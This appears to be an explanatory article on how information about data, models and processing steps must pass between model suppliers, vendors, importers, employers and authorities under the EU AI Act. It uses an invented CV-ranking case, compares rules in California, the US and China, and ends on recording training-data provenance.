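# Internal transparency along the AI value chain: tracing data, models and processing steps so that others can check them

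## What is internal transparency, and how does it differ from informing the people affected?

Internal transparency means that the organisations that build, import, sell, use, audit or supervise an artificial intelligence (AI) system share information about its data, model and processing steps, so that they can check whether it works as claimed. "Internal" refers to this whole group of organisations, not to a single company. External transparency is disclosure to the public and to the people the system affects, such as telling a patient that software read her scan or telling a borrower why the bank refused a loan. Both draw on some of the same records, but the recipients have different powers. A patient can ask for a second opinion, whereas a hospital can stop using the software and an authority can take it off the market.

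### The AI value chain and its roles

Few AI systems come from one maker. One firm may collect and label data, another train a model on it, a third build a product around the model, and a fourth use the product on its customers, patients or staff. This sequence of organisations is the AI value chain. The EU AI Act, the European Union's 2024 law on AI, assigns duties according to a company's place in the chain. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 3* provides convenient terms for these roles. A provider develops an AI system or model, or has one developed, and markets it under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system in its own work. An importer is a person or company in the EU that places a system on the EU market bearing the name of someone established outside the EU. A distributor is anyone else in the supply chain who makes the system available in the EU. A downstream provider integrates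 an AI model, usually from another company, into its own system. Often this is a general-purpose AI model, which can do many kinds of task, such as a large language model.

In an invented example, a company outside the EU, the vendor, sells software that ranks CVs. The software runs on a language model from another firm, the model supplier. An importer places the software on the EU market under the vendor's name. An employer uses it to sort applications for a job and sets the cut-off at 65. One applicant scores 62, and the employer rejects her.

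The vendor is here both a provider and a downstream provider. Its location does not exempt it, since the Act covers anyone who places a system on the EU market. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows line by line that the July 2026 amendments changed neither this rule nor the definitions of the main roles. If the importer put its own brand on the software, it would take on the provider's duties, according to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*. The applicant has no such role, because the Act mentions "affected persons" but does not count them among its actors, as the Austrian regulator RTR points out.

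Her missing three points could have come from several places. The software may have dropped the second page of her CV when it converted the file. The model supplier may have switched to a new version of the model the night before. The vendor may have tuned the ranking on past hiring decisions that penalised career breaks. Or the score may be sound, and the employer may have raised the cut-off from 60 to 65 because too many people applied. No single company holds all of these facts, and the applicant can see none of them. What each party needs to know depends on what it can do about a fault:

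| Party | Role | What it needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Model supplier | Provider of a general-purpose AI model | Which products run on its model, and which of their faults originate in the model |
| Vendor | Provider of the CV-ranking system; downstream provider | Which version of the model answers its requests, what weaknesses the model has, when the supplier will change it, and where its own ranking data came from |
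| Importer | Importer | Whether the vendor has carried out the check that the law demands before sale, and whether the software on offer is the software that passed |
| Employer | Deployer | What the score measures, for which jobs and applicants the vendor tested it, how far a score moves when nothing relevant has changed, and which settings the employer controls |
| Auditor or market surveillance authority (the national authority that checks products on the market) | Outside checker | Which CV text, model version, ranking data, settings and human decisions produced the 62, with evidence beyond the vendor's word |

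### Who is transparent to whom

Gary Kaplan, writing about hospitals, used "external transparency" for openness toward patients and "internal transparency" for openness among everyone who works in the organisation. Kiseleva, Kotzinos and De Hert (2022) applied this distinction to AI in *Transparency of AI in Healthcare as a Multilayered System of Accountabilities*, and sorted transparency by who informs whom.

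In their scheme, external transparency runs from the health professional to the patient. Its legal basis is informed consent, which requires a doctor to tell the patient the purpose, nature, consequences and risks of an intervention before it takes place. Internal transparency runs from the provider of the AI system to the professional. EU medical device law already obliges manufacturers to give users performance figures, residual risks and instructions that they can readily understand, and the three authors wanted it to also require information about the training and validation data. They added a layer beneath these two, "insider" transparency, which runs from the provider to itself. It consists of the developers' own understanding of the system and the records they keep of its design, testing and incidents.

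Kiseleva and colleagues describe the relation between the layers as a ripple effect. A doctor cannot explain to a patient what the provider has not explained to the doctor, and the provider cannot explain more than it understands. In turn, what patients need to know shapes what doctors must ask of providers. This argument is based on EU law and the computer science literature, not on observation of hospitals, and it holds better for some information than for other information. Their list of what a doctor should tell a patient includes the use of AI, the alternatives to it, the system's intended purpose and the accuracy it showed when it won market approval. They concede that all of this is feasible "even for the opaquest systems". Doctors therefore need rather little from the layers beneath to give patients this information, but they need a great deal to explain why the system flagged a particular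 scan.

In hiring, the employer informs the applicant (external transparency), and the vendor informs the employer (internal transparency). The scheme fits this case except that the vendor does not hold all the inside knowledge about its product. The language model belongs to another company, so the vendor's understanding of the product depends partly on what that company chooses to disclose.

Kiseleva and colleagues also use "internal" more broadly, for everyone with a direct or indirect part in health care except patients, including device makers, drug companies and public authorities. Internal transparency along a value chain is internal in this broad sense, which includes the insider layer. Kiseleva and colleagues wrote while the AI Act was still a proposal. Semedo, Valpaços and colleagues (2026) later reviewed 70 studies in *Challenges and Recommendations in Regulating AI Medical Devices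 in the European Union* and found that definitions and terminology were still among the problems researchers reported.

Söderlund (2025), in *AI Transparency in Trustworthy AI*, a doctoral thesis on EU technology law, instead divides transparency by the power of the recipient. She separates transparency for individuals from transparency for oversight bodies and traces both through the AI Act, the Digital Services Act and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law. She concludes that individuals' rights are too limited to secure lawful and robust AI on their own, and that enforcement depends on what oversight bodies can see. How well those bodies use their access depends, in her view, on their resources, their commitment and their independence from political and industry pressure.

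One practical reason to agree with her about individuals is that a rejected applicant sees only one score. To find out whether the software marks down everyone with a career break, somebody has to compare thousands of scores and then look at the data behind them. *Four Facets of AI Transparency* (Larsson, Haresamudram and colleagues, 2023) warns that policies that count on the public to become literate in AI can, at worst, shift the work of scrutiny onto individual users.

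### Traceability, explainability and source code

People can only pass on information that someone has kept. Traceability is the ability to link a system's behaviour to the data, code, settings, decisions and people that produced it. Software engineers use the word more narrowly. *From Traceability to Justifiability* (2026) quotes the international standard ISO/IEC/IEEE 12207, which defines traceability as the degree to which one can establish a relationship between items such as a requirement, a part of the system and a test.

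In *Outlining Traceability* (2021), the computer scientist Joshua Kroll argues that traceability means establishing how a system worked, how its makers created it and for what purpose, in a way that explains why it behaves as it does. Records of the system's construction and operation must connect to the goals of governance and to the human decisions behind the system. In the CV case, an entry showing which version of the model produced the 62 and when would cover operation. On Kroll's account, a checker would also need to know why the vendor used past hiring decisions to measure a good CV, and whether it designed the ranking for the kind of job the employer advertised.

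Kroll insists on purpose because he thinks transparency is useful only insofar as it serves accountability, as he argues in an earlier chapter, *Accountability in Computer Systems* (2020). Accountability requires somebody to answer to the people whose interests are at stake. *From Traceability to Justifiability* objects that the standards' definitions come close to promising a justification, but that even a complete record cannot show whether the justification is any good. The employer's files might show who raised the cut-off to 65, on what day and at which meeting, but other evidence is needed to establish whether 65 separates people who can do the job from people who cannot.

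The guidelines of the EU's expert group on AI, as the project PANELFIT restates them, distinguish between traceability, explainability and communication. Traceability means documenting the datasets, the labelling, the algorithms and the system's decisions, so that people can find out why a decision was wrong. Explainability means being able to explain the technical process and the human decisions around it to a given audience. Communication means telling people that they are dealing with a machine and what it can and cannot do.

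Computer scientists often define these terms more narrowly. In *Get Your Act Together*, Gyevnar, Ferguson and Schafer (2023) call a system interpretable if it is simple enough for a reasonably skilled person to follow from input to output, as with a linear formula that predicts a country's population from past figures. They call a system explainable if its output comes with an automatically generated explanation. They caution that an explanation a program infers afterwards may distort how the system reached its decision.

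Traceability can exist without either property. Developers can record every dataset, setting and version behind a language model and still be unable to state why it gave a CV 62 points. Conversely, anyone can follow a five-line scoring formula, but nobody can trace its weights if its makers never recorded where they came from. Kiseleva and colleagues use a European Parliament report's distinction between the transparency of algorithms and the transparency of their use to point out that, although an algorithm may be opaque, the data and the conduct of the people around it need not be.

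Internal transparency also differs from publishing source code. Published code is available to everyone, while companies share much of the information for internal transparency in confidence with each other or with an authority. Code also covers only part of what a checker needs. The vendor's code would show how the program sends a CV to the language model and turns the answer into a number, but it would not contain the model's learned parameters, the training data or the employer's cut-off. A checker also couldn't tell from the published code whether the employer's computers are running the same program.

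For that last purpose, a checker needs an exact way to identify a file. A hash is a short string that a fixed calculation derives from a file's contents. SHA-256, a common calculation, produces 64 characters whether the file holds one CV or an entire language model. *Artifact Binary Provenance*, documentation from the software company Kosli, explains that the same file always gives the same hash and that changing a single byte gives a different one. If the importer's copy has the same hash as the copy that passed the tests, it is the same software. A digital signature ties a file to whoever signed it. The signer computes it with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can verify that the holder of the secret key signed exactly that file. The signature does not guarantee that the file's contents are true, and someone who steals the key can sign too. A version identifier, such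 as "2.3", is a convenient label that people choose. The vendor could put the same label on a changed file, so Kosli treats such labels as fallible and requires the hash as well.

### What the applicant can ask for

The applicant is entitled to much less than the employer needs, and mainly from the employer. She is entitled first to notice, because a deployer that uses certain high-risk systems to make or help make decisions about people must inform those people, according to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 26*. High-risk systems are those put to uses listed in the Act's Annex III, or safety parts of regulated products. Annex III includes software that screens or filters job applications, as RTR's *Deployer obligations* confirms. A recital in the Act's preamble, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, adds that the notice should state the system's intended purpose and the type of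 decisions it makes, and mention the right to an explanation.

The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86* sets out that right. It applies when a deployer makes a decision about a person based on a high-risk system's output, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can then obtain from the deployer "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision.

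The two provisions apply from different dates. The July 2026 amendments moved the requirements for Annex III systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026). The delay covers the first three sections of the Act's Chapter III (ai-act-law.eu, *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*), which include the employer's duty to give notice. Article 86 is in a later chapter and has applied since August 2026. However, it is doubtful whether the applicant could use it yet, because the rules that classify a system as high-risk are also delayed.

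For now, the GDPR gives her a firmer basis. It provides for "meaningful information about the logic involved" where a decision rests solely on automated processing, and lets the person contest the decision. Scholars long disputed whether this amounted to a right to an explanation. As Gyevnar and colleagues recount, some derived such a right from Articles 13 to 15 and 22, others doubted that it existed, and Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale warned that it could be illusory, because a firm could give an explanation that nobody could use to challenge the outcome. In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice strengthened the applicant's position in its judgment on the credit-scoring firm Dun & Bradstreet Austria, holding that a person can demand an explanation of the procedure and principles that the firm actually applied to her data.

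Which rules apply depends largely on whether a recruiter looked at the applications that scored below 65. If the software alone rejected them, the GDPR's rules on automated decisions apply. If a recruiter considered each one alongside its score, Article 86 fits better because it also covers decisions in which humans took part. However, Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right. According to an opinion article from the research group AlgoSoc, it is likely to have limited practical effect for that reason and because it covers only high-risk systems.

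An employer that takes these duties seriously would tell the applicant that software ranked her CV, what part the score played in the rejection, that she fell three points short, and which parts of the CV counted most. With that information, she could object that the software had misread her employment dates. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from the European consumer organisation BEUC, sets the same test for an explanation, which is that people must be able to challenge the decision effectively. Article 86 does not cover the ranking data, the vendor's test results or the history of the model's versions. If a new version of the model caused the three-point shortfall, even an honest employer will leave that out unless the model supplier told the vendor about the change and the vendor told the employer.

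## Who must hand what information to whom under the law?

Two chapters of the AI Act determine whether a model supplier must tell the vendor that a language model has changed, and whether the vendor must then tell the employer. Chapter III covers high-risk systems, which include the vendor's CV-ranking software. Chapter V covers general-purpose models, such as the one inside that software. The Chapter V duties already apply, but the Chapter III duties for hiring software start on 2 December 2027, so vendors, importers and employers do not yet owe one another most of what Chapter III requires.

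### The provider's technical documentation

The provider of a high-risk system must write the technical documentation, which is the fullest record of the system. In the CV case, the vendor must finish this file before it puts the software on the market and keep it up to date afterwards. The European Commission's *Article 11* requires the file to demonstrate that the system meets the Act's requirements and to give authorities "the necessary information in a clear and comprehensive form" to assess this.

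The European Commission's *Annex IV* lists the minimum contents under nine headings. They would help with three of the four possible causes of the applicant's missing points:

- **The lost second page.** The file must specify the input data where appropriate and describe the testing procedures, with test logs and with reports that the responsible people have dated and signed. A checker could see whether the vendor ever tested the conversion of CV files. What happened to this particular CV is a matter for the system's logs, which separate articles govern.
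- **The new model version.** The vendor must describe any pre-trained systems from other companies and how it used, integrated or modified them. It must also record software versions and the relevant changes it made over the system's life.
- **The biased hiring data.** The file must describe where the training data came from, how the vendor obtained, selected, labelled and cleaned it, how accurate the system is for specific groups, and how the vendor measured potentially discriminatory impacts. Article 10 adds quality criteria for the data itself.

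The raised cut-off would not appear there, because the employer chose it.

Annex IV also requires the vendor to record some of the reasons that Kroll considers essential to traceability. The vendor must document its key design choices, the rationale and assumptions behind them, and why its performance measures suit this system. It would therefore have to write down why it treated past hiring decisions as a guide to good candidates.

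The readers of this file are authorities and notified bodies, the outside organisations that assess some products before sale. Among Annex III systems, notified bodies currently have a role only for biometric ones, according to the preamble of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the act that made the July amendments. The vendor of hiring software therefore checks its own product, and nobody outside the company has to read the file until an authority asks for it. Article 11 does not give the employer a right to see it.

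Article 18 requires the provider to keep the file for ten years after the system goes on the market, however long customers use it. The provider must also keep the records of its quality management system and its declaration of conformity, a signed statement that the system complies with the law. Member states must decide how these documents stay available if the provider goes bankrupt or closes during that period. A provider outside the EU must also appoint an authorised representative inside it, who keeps a copy of the file for the same ten years so that authorities can get it without pursuing a company abroad.

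Small and medium-sized companies may supply the Annex IV elements in a simplified form, and the July amendments extended this option to "small mid-caps", firms that have just outgrown that category. The Commission must provide the form, and notified bodies must accept it. Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, has written its own guide to the contents and retention of the file, the *Technical documentation guideline*, as part of a regulatory sandbox, a scheme in which companies develop systems under an authority's supervision.

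Whether the file describes the system in use matters more than its format. *Transparency towards Stakeholders*, a training text on EU data protection and AI law, gives the example of a hospital whose documents omit a change to the model behind its diagnostic tool. The data protection authority might then order safeguards that are irrelevant to the current model. The CV vendor runs the same risk whenever its model supplier makes a change without telling it.

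### What the employer, importer and distributor receive

The employer receives instructions for use. The version of Article 13 in RGPD's *Article 13 Transparency and provision of information to deployers* requires these instructions to give "concise, complete, correct and clear information" that deployers can understand. They must state the system's intended purpose, its accuracy and robustness, the circumstances that could affect them, and the known risks of use and foreseeable misuse. They must also describe the human oversight the system needs, its maintenance and updates and, where relevant, how to collect and read its logs. Performance for specific groups of people and information about the training data need to be included only "when appropriate".

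This covers much of what the employer needs to know about a score, but it covers changes less well. Article 13 requires the instructions to describe changes that the provider planned at the time of the initial conformity assessment, but it does not list a model switch that the vendor did not foresee. If the switch made the published accuracy figures wrong, the vendor would have to correct them, since the instructions must be correct. If it affected the system's compliance, the vendor would also need a new conformity assessment. A switch that changes some applicants' scores by three points without changing average accuracy might trigger neither duty.

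The importer receives evidence that the paperwork exists. Before it places the CV software on the market it must verify four things, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 23* sets out:

- The vendor has carried out the conformity assessment.
- The vendor has drawn up the technical documentation.
- The software bears the CE marking, by which a provider indicates that a product meets EU rules, and comes with the declaration of conformity and instructions.
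- The vendor has appointed an authorised representative.

The importer must keep the instructions, the declaration and any notified body's certificate for ten years. It need not hold the technical documentation, but it must make sure that authorities can get it. If the importer has sufficient reason to think that the system breaks the rules, or that someone has falsified the system or its documents, it must not sell the system until the vendor has fixed the problem. If the system also presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, the importer must inform the vendor, the representative and the authorities.

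Article 23 does not expressly require the importer to compare the software it sells with the software that passed the assessment, by checking a hash or otherwise. An importer could do everything the article lists and still pass on an altered copy without noticing.

A distributor has less to check. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 24 Obligations of Distributors*, it must check for the CE marking, the declaration and the instructions, and that the importer has put its name and contact details on the product or its papers. It must also verify that the provider has identified itself and has a quality management system. The article doesn't set how long distributors must keep documents. On request, a distributor must give authorities any information and documents they need about its own checks and corrective steps to establish conformity, according to the text of *Article 24* on euaiact.com.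 In practice, a distributor can show that it saw the right papers, but can show little about how the software works.

### Component suppliers and new providers

The vendor cannot fill in Annex IV alone, because other companies have some of the required information. Article 25(4) therefore requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and any third party that supplies an AI system, model, tool, service, component or process for it. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply fully with the Act. The July amendments added "AI model" to the list, which made clear that the language model's supplier must sign such an agreement.

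The parties decide what "necessary information" means in their case. The CV vendor could insist on thirty days' notice of a new model version and access to the old one for comparison. A small vendor that buys its model through a website, on standard terms, may have little chance of getting such clauses. The Act allows the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, to publish voluntary contract terms, which small buyers could at least cite when negotiating.

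Article 25(4) exempts suppliers that offer tools, services, processes or components to the public under a free and open-source licence from the written agreement requirement. The AI Act Service Desk text states that this exemption does not cover general-purpose models. A volunteer who publishes a program for converting CVs to text therefore needs no written agreement with the vendor, but a company that publishes a language model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour, apparently does. It is unclear how this will work when thousands of firms download a model without contacting its maker. The licence might serve as the written agreement, but the article does not settle this.

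The amendments also made breaching Article 25(2) and (4), including by withholding information, punishable by fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for smaller firms. The fines apply to "providers and operators". AGORA's *EU AI Act*, a copy of the original law, defines an operator as a provider, product manufacturer, deployer, authorised representative, importer or distributor. The model supplier counts as a provider. A firm that only labels training data may be none of these, so if it withholds information, the vendor might be fined instead.

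Article 25 also determines who must write the file when a system changes hands. A distributor, importer, deployer or other third party takes over the provider's role if it rebrands a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another AI system so that it becomes high-risk. A substantial modification is a change that the original provider did not foresee or plan in its conformity assessment and that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. Retraining the ranking on the employer's own hiring records might qualify, but raising the cut-off from 60 to 65 probably would not if the vendor built the cut-off as a setting for customers.

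The original provider then ceases to be the provider of that specific system and has to help its successor. The July amendments spelled out what this includes where relevant:

- technical documentation sufficient to assess compliance;
- information about known limitations and failure modes;
- targeted technical access, including for testing and validation.

However, the original provider does not have to supply any of this if it has clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. Suppose the employer had instead asked a general office chatbot to rank the CVs. The employer would have become the provider of a high-risk system and would have to give authorities an Annex IV file about software it did not build. If the chatbot's terms of use clearly ruled out hiring, its maker could lawfully decline to help. The clause protects makers when others use their systems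 in ways they never wanted, but it leaves the hardest documentation work to the firms that know least about the system.

For products that already need safety approval under other EU laws, such as medical devices, the manufacturer counts as the provider if the AI safety component is sold or put into service under the manufacturer's name. The manufacturer must then combine the AI and product documentation into a single set.

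### Two files for general-purpose models

The model supplier must keep one file for authorities and another for companies that build on its model. It gives the first to the AI Office or a national authority on request. The European Commission's *Article 53* requires it to make the second available to providers who intend to integrate the model, so the vendor can ask for it before choosing a model. The employer, which only uses the finished product, is not entitled to either file.

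Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 11 Technical Documentation Referred to in Article 53(1), Point (a)* reproduces the list for authorities (Annex XI), and the European Commission's *Annex XII* gives the list for downstream providers:

| Item | Authorities (Annex XI) | Downstream providers (Annex XII) |
|---|---|---|
| Intended tasks and suitable types of AI system | Listed | Listed |
| Acceptable use policies | Listed | Listed |
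| Release date and methods of distribution | Listed | Listed |
| Architecture and number of parameters | Listed | Listed |
| Type and format of inputs and outputs | Listed | Listed, with their maximum size |
| Licence | Listed | Listed |
| Technical means needed for integration | Listed | Listed |
| Interaction with outside hardware and software | Not listed | Listed, where applicable |
| Versions of relevant software | Not listed | Listed, where applicable |
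| Type, provenance and curation of the data | Listed | Listed |
| Amount and scope of the data, how the supplier obtained and selected it, checks for unsuitable sources and bias | Listed | Not listed |
| Training methods, design choices and the reasons for them | Listed | Not listed |
| Computing power and training time | Listed | Not listed |
| Energy consumption | Listed | Not listed |
| For models with systemic risk: evaluation methods and results, adversarial testing, system architecture | Listed | Not listed |

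The term "systemic risk" applies to the most capable models. The Act presumes that a model poses such risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps).

The second file is largely a guide to connecting the model to other software. It includes the maximum input size, which matters to the vendor because a long CV could exceed it. It doesn't include the supplier's tests for bias, which matter at least as much when the product ranks people. Article 53 partly compensates by also requiring that the information give downstream providers "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model and enable them to comply with the Act. The contents listed in Annex XII are therefore a minimum.

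Suppliers of free and open-source models without systemic risk need not prepare either file, provided that the licence allows anyone to access, use, modify and distribute the model and that they publish the weights and information on its architecture and use. Article 53 still requires them to have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. If the vendor built its ranking on an exempt model, it would have to work out the model's weaknesses from public information and its own tests. The Article 25(4) agreement would be its only other legal means of getting information from the supplier.

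A company that adapts a model can become a model provider itself. Teichmann (2026), in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, therefore separates "fine-tuners", who train an existing model further, from integrators, who build it into products. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models set an indicative threshold for becoming a provider: the further training must use more than one third of the computing power that went into the original model. For a model that took 3 × 10²⁵ operations, that means more than 10²⁵. A vendor that tunes a ranking on a few hundred thousand hiring decisions will stay far below this, so it remains a downstream provider and records the tuning in its Annex IV file.

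### The Model Documentation Form

The annexes name topics without saying how precise the answers must be. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code drafted by independent experts for the Commission and published by it in July 2025, fills this gap with a Model Documentation Form. The Code's transparency chapter (European Commission, *Codice di condotta per l'uso dell'IA per finalità generali*, 2025) covers the documentation duties in Annex XII and the first section of Annex XI, while its safety chapter covers the extra items for systemic-risk models.

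The form combines both files in one document and marks which entries go to the AI Office, to national authorities and to downstream providers. Some entries are more precise for one recipient than for another. For example, the AI Office can learn the number of parameters to two significant figures, while downstream providers get a range. Other entries go beyond the wording of the annexes. The supplier must name any earlier general-purpose model from which it made this one and, where available, give evidence of the model's authenticity, such as a hash for a model that customers download or a web address for one that runs on the supplier's computers. For the CV vendor, which sends its requests to the supplier's computers, an address is weaker evidence than a hash because the supplier can change the model without changing the address.

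Signatories of the Code commit to updating the documentation when they release a new version and to keeping earlier versions for ten years after the model goes on the market. They also commit to publishing a contact point and to answering a downstream provider's justified request for further information within 14 days, except in exceptional circumstances. The vendor could therefore find out what changed and compare the old entries with the new, but the Code does not require the supplier to warn it before switching to the new version.

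Signing the Code has limited legal effect. Article 53 allows suppliers to rely on the Code to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard exists, and suppliers that do not rely on it must show another adequate way of complying. But the European Union act confirms that the Code gives no presumption of conformity, so the Commission can still find that a signatory's documentation falls short.

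### The duties in the CV case

The table follows the information through the invented example and adds the date from which each duty applies:

| From | To | What | Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model supplier | Vendor | Annex XII file and whatever else the vendor needs to understand the model | Art. 53(1)(b) | 2 August 2025 |
| Model supplier | AI Office, national authorities | Annex XI file, on request | Art. 53(1)(a) | 2 August 2025 |
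| Model supplier and other component suppliers | Vendor | Information, access and help that the written agreement specifies | Art. 25(4) | 2 December 2027 |
| Vendor | Authorities | Annex IV file, kept for ten years | Arts. 11, 18 | 2 December 2027 |
| Vendor | Employer | Instructions for use | Art. 13 | 2 December 2027 |
| Vendor | Importer | CE marking, declaration, instructions, and evidence of the assessment and the file | Art. 23 | 2 December 2027 |
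| Importer | Authorities | Its ten-year copies and whatever else shows conformity, on request | Art. 23 | 2 December 2027 |
| Distributor | Authorities | Information about its own checks, on request | Art. 24 | 2 December 2027 |
| Original provider | Company that has taken over the provider's role | Documentation, known failures, technical access | Art. 25(2) | 2 December 2027 |

Almost all the required information goes downstream or to an authority. The model supplier needs to know which faults in its customers' systems originate in its model, but none of these articles requires the vendor to report them to the supplier. The written agreement could require this if the supplier asks for it.

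The European Commission's *Article 74* lets authorities go beyond the files and access a high-risk system's datasets and, under strict conditions, its source code. If the model supplier sold its own CV-ranking product, the information might go to the AI Office instead of a national authority, because the AI Office generally supervises systems made by the same company as the underlying model.

### What applies in December 2026

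Model suppliers have had to provide both files since 2 August 2025, but those whose models were already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission could not impose fines for the first year. The rules became enforceable on 2 August 2026, as Euronews reported in *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026).

The July amendments postponed the duties for hiring software and the other Annex III uses. They also moved the duties for safety components of regulated products from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Until December 2027, the CV vendor is entitled to information about the language model, but the Act does not require the vendor to pass any of it on to the employer. The GDPR fills a little of this gap. A company that hires another to process personal data on its behalf must set the conditions in a contract, and *Transparency towards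 Stakeholders* advises such customers to require the information they need for their own compliance. An employer can already do this if the vendor's software processes its applicants' data.

For many products, the delay will last beyond the date when the high-risk rules begin to apply. Systems already on the market by then fall under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards. According to the preamble to the amending act, once a provider has lawfully sold one unit, it may keep selling units of the same type and model without additional obligations. A vendor that launches its CV software in November 2027 could thus sell it to private employers for years without an Annex IV file. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The act does not specify whether replacing the underlying language model is a significant design change, which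 matters for software like this because models change every few months.

Regulated products may also be subject to fewer duties. By 2 August 2027 the Commission must specify where other product law already gives equivalent protection, and it may then limit how far Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25 apply to those products. These articles contain nearly every information duty described above for high-risk systems. The amendments also moved machinery out of the Act's ordinary high-risk regime, and the Commission will add corresponding requirements to the machinery rules.

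Legislators gave late standards as one reason for the postponement. A harmonised standard is a technical specification that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Once the Commission publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows the standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers. In 2023 the Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to deliver AI standards by April 2025, but they missed that date. The first draft reached public consultation in October 2025. It was prEN 18286, on quality management. Another draft, prEN 18229-1, covers logging, transparency and human oversight, and would directly affect the instructions for employers. In July 2026 the amending act still described the preparation of standards and guidance and the appointment of national authorities as delayed.

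Providers can comply without applying harmonised standards, but they have more to write. Annex IV requires them to list the harmonised standards they applied or, if they applied none, to describe in detail the solutions they chose instead. Two providers could write such descriptions of the same safeguard in ways that an authority would struggle to compare.

### Rules with other addressees

California, the US health department and China have each written disclosure rules for AI that choose a different main recipient.

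California's Assembly Bill 2013 requires developers of generative AI systems available to Californians to publish a summary of their training data on their websites. The summary must cover twelve topics, including the sources or owners of the datasets, the number and types of data points, whether the data includes copyrighted material or personal information, whether the developer bought or licensed it, and when the developer collected it. The law applies to systems released since January 2022 and also covers anyone who substantially modifies a system, for instance by fine-tuning. It took effect on 1 January 2026, although the AI company xAI had sued days earlier to stop it, arguing among other things that it forced companies to give away trade secrets. The CV vendor could read such a summary without asking permission and learn what kinds of text went into the language model, but not how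 the model performs, since the law covers only data.

The US rule on decision-support tools, known as HTI-1, is meant to inform clinicians. It sets conditions for software makers that want federal certification for their electronic health record systems. Certification is voluntary, but hospitals need certified software to avoid cuts in some federal payments. If a certified product includes a predictive tool supplied by the maker, such as one that estimates a patient's risk of sepsis, users must be able to see 31 "source attributes" in plain language. These include the tool's purpose, the uses its developer warns against, the data behind it, the steps taken to make it fair, the results of validation and the schedule for updates. Article 13 requires similar information, but HTI-1 puts it inside the software the doctor is using rather than in a manual that may stay with the hospital's purchasing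 department.

Certified products have had to meet this requirement since 1 January 2025, but in December 2025 the health department proposed a further rule, HTI-5, that would remove the source attributes as part of a wider cut in certification requirements. A hospital that relies on these attributes needs to check whether a final version of the rule has taken effect.

China's rules require disclosure to the regulator. Under the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since 15 August 2023, providers whose services to the public could influence opinion or mobilise people must complete a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator. In practice, they need its approval before launch. The filing includes the provider's own security assessment, its rules for labelling data, its list of blocked keywords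 and its test questions. During inspections, the provider must also explain the source, scale and type of its training data and how its algorithm works.

The assessment has numerical thresholds of a kind that the EU annexes lack. Under the technical document TC260-003 of February 2024, which preceded a national standard in force since November 2025, providers are to draw at least 4,000 items of training data at random and have people inspect them, and at least 96% must be acceptable. "Acceptable" refers mainly to the content, including its politics, so a dataset could pass and still lead to a ranking that penalises career breaks. The public can see the regulator's lists of services that have completed the filing, but not the assessments, and a company that buys a filed model has no right to see them either. The Measures do not cover firms that use generative AI internally without offering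 it to the public, so a Chinese employer ranking CVs on its own computers would have nothing to file under them.

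## How is training data traced from its source to the finished training set?

The CV vendor's technical documentation must describe where its training data came from and how the vendor selected, labelled and cleaned it. Someone has to record this while the data is being collected and processed, because it cannot be reconstructed from the finished training set, which contains only the CVs that were kept. Provenance is the recorded origin of a dataset, such as which employers supplied the CVs and on what terms. Lineage is the recorded chain of steps that turned one dataset into another.

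### What to record at each step

Most training sets go through seven steps, in an order that varies. The record for each step should contain a hash of every input and output file, the code version and its parameters, the number of items before and after, and the name of whoever decided on the step, with the reason. The hashes link the records, because the output hashes of one step must match the input hashes of the next. If they do not, somebody changed the data between the two steps without recording it.

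A full entry also lets a checker who still has the input file rerun the step. The checker runs the same code with the same parameters, including the seed that fixes any random choices, and compares the hash of the result with the recorded one. This works for a filter with a fixed rule, but not for labels that people assigned by judgement.

Each step also needs some details of its own:

| Step | What the CV vendor does | What else to record |
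|---|---|---|
| Collection | Obtains CVs and hiring decisions from employers | Source, dates, the period the CVs cover, the purpose for which the employer first collected them |
| Licensing | Establishes what it may do with them | The contract or licence itself, its date, restrictions that apply to later copies |
| Filtering | Drops CVs that it considers unsuitable | The rule and threshold, and which CVs it dropped |
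| Removal of duplicates | Deletes repeated CVs | How similar two CVs must be to count as duplicates, and which copy stays |
| Labelling | Marks CVs as good or bad examples | Instructions, who did the labelling, how often labellers disagreed and who settled it |
| Splitting | Divides the CVs into training, validation and test sets | The seed, and whether it divided by CV or by person |
| Mixing | Decides how often training draws on each source | The weight of each source and the number of repetitions |

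The labellers matter because the model learns from their judgement. Kalokyri, Kalantzopoulos and colleagues (2025) point out in *AI Model Passport* that the experience of the radiologists who outline organs and tumours on scans can affect the trained model. They want a record of every change to the raw data and everyone involved. In the CV case, the labellers are the recruiters whose past decisions the vendor uses as examples, and many of them may not know this.

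Mistakes in splitting the data can make a model look better than it is. The vendor trains on one part of the data, uses the validation set to choose between versions and measures the chosen version's performance on the test set. If an applicant sent nearly the same CV to two employers, one copy can end up in the training set and the other in the test set. The model then scores well partly because it was trained on a nearly identical CV. Neither file looks wrong by itself, but a record of how the vendor removed duplicates and split the data would reveal the overlap.

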